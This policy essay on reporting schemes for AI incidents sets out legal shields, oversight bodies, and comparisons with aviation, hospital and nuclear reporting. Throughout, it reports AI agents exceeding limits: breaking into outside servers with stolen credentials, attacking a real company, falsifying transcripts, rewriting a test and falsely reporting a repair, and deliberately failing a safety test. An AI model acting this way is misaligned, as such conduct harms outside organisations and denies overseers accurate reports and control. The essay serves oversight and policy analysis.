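|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Yes | Flaws, stolen credentials, servers entered | Impossible tasks; the wish to fool the scorer |
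| Claude Opus 4.7 in a real company's systems | Yes | Method of entry; data exposed | That it recognized the system as real and continued |
| Medicare portal | Yes, but the Act excludes the recipient | Weakness in the portal, if shared with an eligible recipient | Any report sent to Services Australia |
| RubyGems | Yes | Packages, accounts, attempted exploit | The tasks the agents were working on |
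| Agents falsifying their own transcripts | Probably, if the transcripts serve security monitoring | How the agents altered the record | Why they did it |
| Gym booking assistant | Probably | Weakness in the booking system | The customer's instructions |
| Payroll agent | Doubtful | The altered test, at most | The false report of a repair |
| Model that deliberately fails a safety test | No | None | The whole report |

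The Act lets companies share with other "non-Federal" organizations, but its definition of these excludes foreign governments and their agencies. OpenAI's email to Services Australia in the Medicare case would therefore have had no protection under the Act, however promptly the company had sent it. A report to the European Commission's AI Office would probably be unprotected too.

The Act excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service. In the gym case, booking too early through an ordinary button might have fallen under that exclusion, but the assistant altered the booking system.

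### What the protections leave open

Even when a report qualifies, the Act protects the developer only from suits about the report. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for sending it a list of stolen credentials, a court would have to dismiss the case, but the Act would not protect OpenAI from a suit over the theft itself.

The Act also creates no privilege (a right to keep a document out of court), so a plaintiff can still demand the report from OpenAI itself, even though the report is exempt from freedom-of-information law. The Act preserves existing privileges only for information shared with the federal government, so a developer that sends its lawyers' analysis to an ISAC may lose the right to withhold it. The Act also leaves contracts intact, so the liability shield may not override a developer's promise of confidentiality to a customer.

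Federal agencies may still use shared indicators to investigate and prosecute certain crimes, including offenses under the hacking law. The restriction on regulators protects only lawful activities, and it is debatable whether a test remains lawful once its agents have broken into another company. Regulators can also act on the same facts if they learn them from another source, such as a report required by state or European law.

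Protecting organizations from the consequences of sharing information removes most of the risk for a victim, but sharing is not the main source of risk for a developer reporting its own system.

### Antitrust risk outside the Act

The antitrust exemption covers only what the rest of the Act covers. Two developers can probably rely on it when they discuss how OpenAI's agents got past its package service, but probably not when they discuss why their coding agents claim to have finished work they haven't done.

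Antitrust law usually allows companies to exchange technical information if the exchange does not reduce competition. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement dealt with technical security data, however, and AI developers are few, compete closely and have unreleased products to protect. From a report on a research prototype, a rival can learn what the developer is training and when it may be ready. If developers used the meetings to agree on delaying a type of product, they would face much greater antitrust risk, even if their purpose was safety.

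A scheme can reduce the risk by having its own staff receive the reports and remove release dates, prices, customers' names and plans. The warning to members should describe the fault, how to test for it and possible precautions, and leave each member to decide whether to keep using the product.

### An expiry date in December

The Act has been expired or close to expiry for more than a year. It first lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since extended it through temporary spending laws. The law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the renewal of February 3, 2026 applied retroactively from the first lapse and lasted until September 30, 2026. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that Congress then moved the expiry date to December 11. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*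 (2026) identifies the current extension as Public Law 119-103, approved on September 2.

Congress had not passed another stopgap as of November 30. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) thought one was the most likely outcome, perhaps lasting until February or March. A new spending law would not automatically extend the Act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) needed a separate section to change the Act's expiry date in the last extension.

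A longer renewal of the cybersecurity information-sharing law has broad support. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that three dozen business groups asked for one before the December deadline. They wanted it to last ten years and to be part of the annual defense bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The obstacle is a dispute over government pressure on social media companies. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will not support a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressing those companies to restrict speech.

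If the Act lapses, its protections continue for information that companies shared beforehand. Anything they share afterwards is unprotected unless Congress again makes the renewal retroactive. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the Act. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing but that the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. A misbehavior scheme would also be new, so the same uncertainty might keep it from starting.

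Daniel thought the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update. His example was distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model by training another on its outputs. An update limited to such attacks on AI would still leave out the payroll agent.

A federal AI task force discussed a separate approach on November 12. According to EconoTimes, which cites Reuters, its members considered how to let operators in fields such as banking and energy disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents. The task force did not adopt any rule or new protection. As reported, the legal protection discussed was for operators, who would usually be victims, rather than for developers.

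### CIPAC and its successor

Companies could also talk to the government through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2006 and ended in March 2025. CIPAC's main legal benefit was an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires many groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and publish their records. The exemption let companies describe weaknesses to officials in private.

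At least one security-industry analysis argues that CIPAC's successor, ANCHOR-CI, leaves a gap in liability protection. A company should check this claim against ANCHOR-CI's charter before speaking at a meeting. Even CIPAC did not give its members immunity from suits over the incidents they discussed. Restoring its terms in full would let OpenAI explain its scorer in a closed meeting, but Hugging Face could still sue.

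### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting program the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead. NASA has expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots, and it still runs the program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

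A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of what went wrong. The reporter's name and contact details are on a separate strip, which NASA date-stamps and returns as proof that the person reported. Analysts may call the reporter for more detail before NASA returns the strip. NASA removes identifying information before putting the report in its public database, and sends alerts about urgent hazards to those who can correct them.

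The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report in an enforcement action. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still record it, but it will waive the fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person to have committed another violation in the past five years.
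- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.

Accidents and criminal offenses fall outside the system altogether. NASA passes such reports to the authorities with the names still attached.

Several of these rules would suit AI incidents. The deadline encourages prompt reporting, and because it runs from when the person becomes aware of the violation, a developer that finds a problem in old transcripts could still meet it. The test for inadvertence also works if it applies to the company's conduct. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face on purpose, but protection should depend on whether OpenAI knowingly accepted the risk.

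The exclusion for accidents also has a counterpart for AI incidents. A near miss inside a developer's own network could receive the fullest protection, and an intrusion that has already harmed an outsider could receive less. The message board on OpenAI's package service was such a near miss, and a report about it would have been equivalent to the United crew's warning.

Anonymity would protect AI developers less well than it protects pilots. Many pilots fly the same aircraft on the same routes, so a report can omit names and still be useful. A useful account of the Hugging Face intrusion would identify OpenAI even if it left out the company's name. Pilots also have an incentive that developers lack, because reporting mistakes can make their own flights safer.

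A larger difference is that the FAA can waive its own penalties, while a voluntary AI body has none to waive and can't waive those of California or the European Union. Without an agreement with regulators, such a body could copy NASA's reporting form and procedures but would offer little of the protection that made pilots use them.

NASA's system was also built around individuals. The FAA's separate program for companies is a closer model for AI developers. Under its Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that discovers its own inadvertent violation can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA promptly, before the agency finds out by other means. The airline must also stop the violation immediately and make a lasting fix that satisfies the FAA. An equivalent rule for AI would make protection depend on what the developer does after reporting, and OpenAI's quick return to testing in early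 July might have disqualified the company.

### How hospitals protect their analysis

Hospitals face a problem more like a developer's, because they have to study their own mistakes and injured patients may sue over the same events. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created patient safety organizations, which collect and analyze hospitals' reports. The Department of Health and Human Services certifies these organizations, and hospitals join voluntarily.

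The Act protects "patient safety work product", which includes reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization and sends to it, as well as the organization's own analysis. Plaintiffs generally cannot demand this material or use it in court. The privilege also applies in disciplinary proceedings and against freedom-of-information requests. A judge can allow the material to be used in a criminal case, but only after reviewing it privately and finding that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

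Original records have no such protection. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, the medical record showing the dose stays available to the patient's lawyers. The hospital can't make that record privileged by sending a copy to the patient safety organization, but its discussion of why the nurse picked up the wrong bottle can remain confidential.

This division suits AI incidents better than any part of the 2015 Act. In the payroll case, the transcript, the altered test and the customer's file history would count as original records, while the developer's analysis of how training taught the agent to rewrite tests would be privileged. The protection would depend on why the developer wrote the analysis, so it would apply whether or not the agent had entered anyone's system.

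Medicine has run into two difficulties that drafters of an AI law should expect, the first of which is overlap with mandatory reporting. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that reports of adverse incidents were not privileged where state law required hospitals to create and keep them. Likewise, a developer should not be able to hide a report that California requires by also sending it to a voluntary body. The developer would need to keep the required report and the voluntary analysis separate from the start.

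Confidentiality also makes it harder to warn people. Patient safety organizations must keep identifiable work product confidential, with limited exceptions. They can still spread general lessons because many hospitals have similar accidents, but the users of a faulty coding agent need to know which agent it is. An AI law would therefore have to separate the warning, which names the product and describes its behavior, from the privileged analysis of the causes.

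Patients can obtain their own medical records, but the companies that Claude entered had no access to its transcripts. A privilege that leaves original records open does little to help a victim who doesn't know the records exist, or who asks for them after the developer has deleted them.

### Does protection excuse negligence?

Critics say such laws reward carelessness. A developer could run agents with weak containment, report each escape and claim protection, while its victims paid for the damage. The objection partly applies to the 2015 Act. The law firm Wiggin and Dana noted that earlier versions of the liability shield contained an exception for gross misconduct, but the version in the U.S. Code does not. Even a reckless act of sharing can therefore be protected if it meets the Act's other conditions.

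The usual reply is that the law can protect the report and still allow lawsuits over the conduct. Under such a law, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's voluntary analysis as evidence, but it could sue over the intrusion and prove its case with server logs, transcripts and testimony. Writing the analysis would neither harm OpenAI nor help it defend what its agents did.

This reply is right in principle, but a plaintiff who cannot see the analysis may never find the evidence. Few plaintiffs would have the resources to repeat the work that Wijk and colleagues did on OpenAI's transcripts. If a developer can label every useful summary as privileged, plaintiffs have a legal right to sue over its conduct but no practical way to do so.

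The protection should therefore have conditions that keep victims in a position to sue:

- **Notice.** The developer tells every identifiable victim what happened, within the scheme's deadline. This notice is not privileged.
- **Preservation.** It suspends deletion of the transcripts, logs and settings, which remain available to courts.
- **Facts stay facts.** It cannot withhold a fact from a court because the same fact also appears in the protected analysis.
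- **Honesty.** It loses the protection if it knowingly files a false report or leaves out something it knows to be important.
- **Correction.** It contains the problem before it resumes the activity that caused it.

OpenAI would have failed the first condition in the Medicare case, because it was slow to tell Services Australia. It could still have earned protection for an early report on the message board in May, when there was no outside victim to notify.

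Some opponents would give no protection at all, arguing that large developers can afford lawsuits and should report anyway. That argument is strongest for intrusions, which victims or researchers may eventually discover, and weakest for near misses and deception inside a developer's own tests, which nobody outside may ever learn about. In those cases, protection does little harm to victims and could bring in reports that developers would otherwise not file.

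Protection should also cover people who report someone else's system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbors for outside evaluators and clear protections for whistleblowers. An evaluator such as Irregular could lose business or be sued for breach of confidence if it warned anyone besides its customers.

Only a legislature can create a privilege that binds courts and outsiders. Until one does, members of a voluntary scheme can agree by contract not to use one another's reports in lawsuits or advertising, and the scheme can refuse to release reports unless a court orders it to. Such an agreement would bind Hugging Face if it joined, but not Services Australia, the gym's customer or the payroll company's employees. A developer could still put technical indicators, a factual notice to victims and the analysis of causes in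 separate files now. It could share the indicators under the 2015 Act for as long as the Act lasts. The analysis would be ready for a privilege if Congress ever created one, but until then the developer should write it assuming that a plaintiff may read it.

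## Choosing the body that receives the reports

A developer could send its report to an existing ISAC, an industry group, the US government, or one of several bodies that have been proposed but not yet created. Most of these deal with attacks on AI or misuse of AI, and it is often unclear whether they would accept a report about a system that misbehaved on its own.

Two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 are a good test. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of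 AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Neither model seems to have broken into anything, so a body that collects software flaws and malicious addresses would have had nothing to record.

### What the body needs

- **Technical skill.** The staff have to understand both machine learning and computer security. Gekker and colleagues point out that few people do.
- **Access to developers.** Someone at the developer has to answer the phone and look at the transcripts.
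- **Trust.** Companies have to believe that a candid report won't end up with a rival or a journalist.
- **Independence.** The body must be able to issue a warning that its largest funder would rather keep quiet.
- **Legal cover.** Reporting should not expose a company to more lawsuits than silence would.
- **Reach.** Warnings have to get to the hospitals, banks and payroll companies that run the system.

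The 2015 Act treats the private candidates alike, so legal protection gives little reason to choose one over another. It matters more for government bodies, because protection from liability may depend on which federal channel a developer uses.

Trust and independence often conflict. Developers will speak most freely to a body they control, but deployers have the least reason to believe such a body. Workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) draw a related distinction between information sharing, a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning, and incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority. One organization can do both, but a company that has just received a formal demand from it will probably share less at its next meeting. American aviation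 avoids this problem by dividing the two roles between NASA and the FAA.

### Candidates built around attackers

IT-ISAC also favors existing ISACs because they look at every threat their members face and can therefore tell them which to deal with first. It argues that each ISAC knows how its industry's peculiarities affect the way a threat appears and what to do about it. It adds that officials could already share what they know about AI through existing trusted channels, and that a new center would spend time and money repeating this work.

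Much of this holds for deployers' reports of misbehavior. An ISAC for hospitals can judge better than an AI specialist what a false entry in a patient's record might lead to, and hospitals already know whom to call. But IT-ISAC's argument was about misuse, so an ISAC's members would first have to change its rules to cover misbehavior. Giving an ISAC access to transcripts would be harder, since a supplier of AI agents cannot become a full member of a body like FS-ISAC. An ISAC's reach also depends on money, as the Multi-State ISAC's loss of about 70% of its members showed. A local police department that had left that center would not have received a warning about false tips through it.

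The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a separate AI-ISAC to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's AI center and the White House's cyber office. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that the plan for the center was still a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He also wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private bodies. The government does not appear to have launched the center by early December.

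CISA, the agency best placed to host an AI-ISAC, has lost influence. According to a source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), it was short of resources and leadership. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that would have the government recognize AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA in charge. That would give an AI-ISAC a formal sector to serve, but its scope would still need rewriting, because the report's stated concern is protecting models and data centers from cyberthreats, and the visa and police cases involved no threat to the models.

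In mid-July, the same week that Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion, the White House announced another arrangement, a coordination group in which AI developers, including makers of open-source models, and providers of essential services tell each other about software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems discover. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the White House cyber director did not name the developers. The flaw in OpenAI's package service would fall within the group's scope, but the agents' reason for exploiting it would not. Still, the group has an advantage over most other candidates because it includes both developers and some of the largest deployers.

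*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion center to connect the government with the leading AI companies. Hersman worries about misuse, especially in biology, where companies can't see the classified intelligence on who is seeking dangerous abilities. The center would address how "malign actors" acquire and use such abilities, but the visa case involved no malign actor. Hersman cites similar ideas from three think tanks. One of them, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wants a federal point of contact for "AI risk information", a phrase that might be broad enough to include misbehavior by the AI system itself.

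Hersman's account of June 2026 bears on whether developers would trust any government body. On June 12 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over what the company called a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's restrictions). Anthropic restored access on June 30. Hersman concludes that trust is low and that the two sides need more regular channels. That seems right, but a developer's lawyers could also conclude that the company might lose its product if it reports candidly to the government.

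### Candidates that could take misbehavior reports

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members exchange information about exploitable flaws in models, threats such as unauthorized access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement covers some cases in which the AI system itself misbehaves. For example, if agents unexpectedly learn to coordinate an attack, a member could share this as a dangerous capability. The payroll agent probably falls outside the agreement because it has no dangerous capability and no flaw that an outsider would exploit.

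No other candidate has better access than the Forum to the people who train the models, but that access has produced little visible warning. Gekker and colleagues find gaps in the Forum's participation, its depth on security, and its arrangements for structured operational sharing. OpenAI's account of May and June 2026 lists no report to the Forum about the agents' message board. Anthropic, also a member, began searching its old test records only after OpenAI's public announcement. The Forum may do more in private, but deployers are not members and cannot tell whether it does.

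In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organizations started by the chipmaker NVIDIA, made a broader proposal. Its Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would accept confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. "Security incidents" could be read narrowly, and NVIDIA presented the exchange as a response to "agentic cybersecurity incidents". But the Linux Foundation, which published the plan, wrote of "AI operational failures" and recurring failures of control, terms that would cover the payroll agent. According to Muncaster's description of the draft, reviewers would examine the model and everything around it, including its safeguards, tools, monitoring and human operators. So they could consider OpenAI's impossible tasks and scorer.

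The draft also calls for timely notice to affected organizations and for governance in which no single vendor controls the findings. Jacob Krell, the security executive who explained why agent failures often have no fix, expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since nobody publishes an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary. The plan is promising, but SAFE published it as an open request for proposals, so its rules were still unsettled. Its value would also depend on whether the developers with the most transcripts joined. NVIDIA's role needs scrutiny because it sells chips to many of the companies that would be reporting.

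### The new federal channel

The clearest written scope is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to limit the task or keep humans in charge. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI.) An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so an agent hijacked by hidden text is excluded. The guidance distinguishes control incidents, in which an AI system is the *source*, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the *target*.

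This is close to the meaning of misbehavior used here. The guidance's examples include unauthorized financial transactions and unauthorized communications with outsiders, and the second covers the false police tip. The Claude and Gemini break-ins probably qualify too. The developers had told the models to attack something, but not these companies, and the guidance mentions agents that exploit a misconfiguration introduced by human error. The payroll agent is a harder case. It defeated a control on its own work by rewriting the test, but someone would have to decide whether one altered test is "significant". If it had only misreported its work, the developer would have to argue that honest reporting was an implicit policy.

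The guidance also covers near misses, which it defines as events with a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. Notifying the government is one of its ten practices. An earlier federal channel was narrower, since the playbook CISA (2025) released for its public-private partnership dealt with cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems.

It is less clear who will run the new channel and for how long. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, the task force that discussed legal protections in November, has put Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to answer some large questions, so its deadline falls in mid-February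 2027. One of its three subcommittees handles incident reporting and response, EconoTimes reports. CISA helped write the guidance but has been absent from public discussion of the task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, cites experts who think the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA.

The two documents also differ in tone. The guidance is voluntary, but the task force has told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A developer with a serious intrusion will probably report it under either approach, but one with an awkward near miss that nobody else knows about has more reason to wait until the government explains what it will do with the report.

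Of the three agencies, NIST is the most like NASA in aviation, because it has technical staff and no power to punish AI developers. The NSA also has strong technical skills, but it is an intelligence agency, so foreign hospitals or ministries might hesitate to send it details of their systems. If the federal channel lasts, NIST would be the best point of entry.

### The candidates compared

The entries for bodies that do not yet exist are judgments about their plans.

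| Candidate | Misbehavior in written scope? | Technical skill | Access to developers | Trust | Independence | Reach to deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector ISACs | Usually no; members could add it | Strong in security, mixed in AI | Weak | High among members | Good; AI developers do not control them | Strong where membership is broad |
| AI-ISAC | No; threats only, as announced | Unknown | Depends on who joins | Depends on the government's role | Unknown | Planned for critical infrastructure |
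| July coordination group | No; software vulnerabilities | Strong | Good | Untested | Under government direction | Essential services |
| Frontier Model Forum | Partly | Strong | Best | High among members | Weak; consists of developers | Very limited |
| SAFE | Probably, if the final rules keep the broad wording | Untested | Depends on who joins | Untested | Good on paper | Potentially broad |
| Fusion center | No; misuse | Strong in intelligence | Planned | Low at present | Depends on the government's role | Limited |
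| NIST, NSA and CISA | Yes | Strong | Good with US developers | Uncertain | Good toward developers, weaker toward politicians | Uncertain while CISA has a small role |

No candidate does well on every criterion. The bodies closest to the developers have little reach or independence, and those closest to deployers can't access the transcripts.

### How the nuclear industry polices itself

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they realized their mistake in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers. The company had not done so by March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators there made much the same mistake, and part of the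 reactor core melted.

Later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Plants report unusual events to INPO, and its analysts pick out the ones that could happen elsewhere and send recommendations to every operator. Teams that include experts on loan from other utilities visit each plant roughly every two years and check, among other things, whether it has followed those recommendations. INPO also grades the plants. It is a private body funded by the industry, so it appears to have the same conflict of interest as an AI body funded by developers.

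Several pressures make utilities take INPO's assessments seriously. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, where a poor result is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer takes the assessments into account. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers, every reactor operator must contribute, up to a limit that now exceeds $150 million per reactor. After Three Mile Island, utilities also feared that another bad accident anywhere could end nuclear power in the United States.

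Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its senior management was part of the problem, and the chairman and president left in 1988. INPO's criticism had much more effect once a regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

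AI developers face weaker versions of these pressures. Most utilities had regional monopolies when they founded INPO and lost little by helping one another, whereas an AI developer may win customers when a rival has an accident. No law makes Google pay for damage caused by OpenAI's agents. The EU's AI Office can ask a provider to withdraw a model in serious cases, and the US government did force a withdrawal in June, but neither has an established way to act on a peer body's findings yet. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work in AI, but that safety and public trust also require collaboration with the government. The nuclear case suggests that collaboration is not enough, and that a peer body needs the backing of an authority that can stop a member from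 operating.

INPO's members are mainly the companies that run reactors, though suppliers such as Babcock & Wilcox also take part. The AI equivalent would be a body of deployers, which are harmed by a faulty agent and have good reason to ask what the developer knew. Large customers could write a duty to report into their contracts, but antitrust law means they would have to decide this separately.

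INPO is a poor model for deciding what to make public. It keeps its plant evaluations confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold reports that INPO had voluntarily provided. Confidentiality works reasonably well when every operator is a member and gets the recommendations anyway. But if someone else's AI agent alters a gym's booking system, the gym won't be a member and won't get them.

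### Who pays and who decides

Gekker and colleagues favor a dedicated coordination body, such as an AI-ISAC, that would combine reporting, analysis, joint response and contact with governments. They leave details such as membership criteria, tiers of access, decision-making and funding to be worked out, and mention membership fees as one possible source of funding. They also suggest that members might have to report incidents, so that nobody receives warnings without contributing any. The body should keep security and safety work separate from commercial coordination and protect its own systems well, since its files would be valuable to thieves.

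It makes sense to require developers to report in exchange for access to the warnings. Even a developer with no incidents can contribute by sending its quarterly counts and the number of runs it monitored. Extending the requirement to deployers would be a mistake, because a small hospital with nothing to report still needs the warnings.

The conflict of interest is more serious than in an ordinary ISAC. A bank that leaves FS-ISAC is one member among many, but only a few companies build the most capable models, and they would fund the body, compete with one another and appear in its reports. If five developers split the bill equally, each could cut the budget by a fifth by resigning. If developers paid half and deployers paid the rest, one developer's resignation would cut it by a tenth. Having members pay several years in advance would also make it harder for them to punish the staff for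 an unwelcome warning.

Votes on warnings raise a similar problem. Barring a developer from voting on a warning about its own product is not enough, because its rivals could gain customers from the warning. It is therefore better for developers not to make these decisions. Professional staff could decide using published criteria, and a board with a majority of deployers, researchers and representatives of affected third parties could hear appeals. The developer should get a short period, which it cannot extend, to correct errors of fact.

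Evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Three Irregular employees, including Gekker, co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, and the Claude and Gemini break-ins took place in Irregular's test environments. RAND, the research organization behind the review, had outside reviewers look for bias, and these ties don't discredit the recommendations. But if Irregular joined the body that the paper proposes, it could be a member, submit reports and be the subject of one at the same time.

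### One central body or a division of labor

A single body would give everyone one address and one form, and its analysts would see every case. But a funding dispute could shut down the whole scheme, and a break-in could expose every unrepaired fault. Its staff would need to understand medical records, payrolls and power stations as well as model training.

Alternatively, sector ISACs could take reports from deployers, and a specialist body could take them from developers. Each would deal with the companies it knows, but they could all miss a pattern that spans sectors. Suppose 28 customers in 28 industries each catch the payroll agent's successor altering a test, and each tells its own ISAC. Every ISAC would have one odd case, probably too minor to mention to the others, while a central body would have 28 reports about the same version of the same agent.

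The ISACs would therefore have to forward misbehavior reports to the specialist body routinely. Many ISACs' rules require the reporter's consent for this, so the form should ask for it at the start. A shared case number would show when a developer and its customer have reported the same event. The specialist body also has to accept reports directly, because many of those affected have no ISAC. RubyGems, Irregular, the gym's customer and outside researchers would need that route. So might Services Australia, which would probably find an independent nonprofit easier to deal with than an American intelligence agency.

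With these links, the division of labor is the better choice. It uses the trust that ISACs took decades to build and lets the new organization stay small. SAFE's draft principles are the best starting point for the specialist body, and the Frontier Model Forum can keep handling technical exchanges that only developers need. Notices of serious incidents should also go to NIST while the federal channel exists, and to any authority the law requires.

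The companies would still need to agree on who reports what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes a meeting of more than 400 people in May and lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects that need clarifying. Until someone settles this, the simplest rule is that the first company to notice an incident reports it, even if another company will probably report it too. Handling two reports of the same event takes an analyst a few minutes, and in the Hugging Face case, having two reports was how both companies learned what had happened.

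## Checking and investigating reports

When two companies report the same event, an analyst can compare their accounts, but most misbehavior reports will each come from a single company, which will usually control the model, the records and the explanation. A warning about a malicious internet address is much easier to test, because any bank can look up the address and search its own logs for it. Nobody outside the payroll agent's developer can rerun the exact version at fault, read all its transcripts or confirm that retraining has fixed it.

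An honest developer can still file a wrong report. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real companies because it took them for part of a simulation. In September, after running experiments on the models, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It had also missed a fourth incident, from January, because its first search left out a set of transcripts from machines with internet access. Anthropic had all this evidence in July but reviewed it quickly in order to disclose the incidents sooner. A receiving body with only the July report could not have found either mistake.

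### What METR proposed

On July 28, a week after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

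METR's first set of questions is about what happened. Investigators should find out which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They should also ask whether the agents deceived people, colluded with each other, or would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second set is about causes. Investigators should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

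Investigators can't answer these questions from documents alone. They would have to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or the original test environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for earlier cases. In the most thorough inquiries, they would remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones first to establish the basic facts.

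Developers will probably resist the demands about training more than the others, since their training methods are among the secrets they most want to keep from competitors. Outside access also carries a security risk. METR reported in an August notice in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, reduces that risk.

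### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed on terms with METR on July 29, a day after the proposal came out. The three investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back after their drafts raised questions about the data.

The extra visits gave the investigators information that would have been missing from a report written after two days. For the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in the agents' project, was an agent's name. The name usually referred to an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

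They also checked whether the new set of transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but gaps in individual transcripts reduced the share they could see to a bit over 90%. Any investigator with two records of the same events can check one against the other in this way.

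OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they for testing only?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to the misbehavior?

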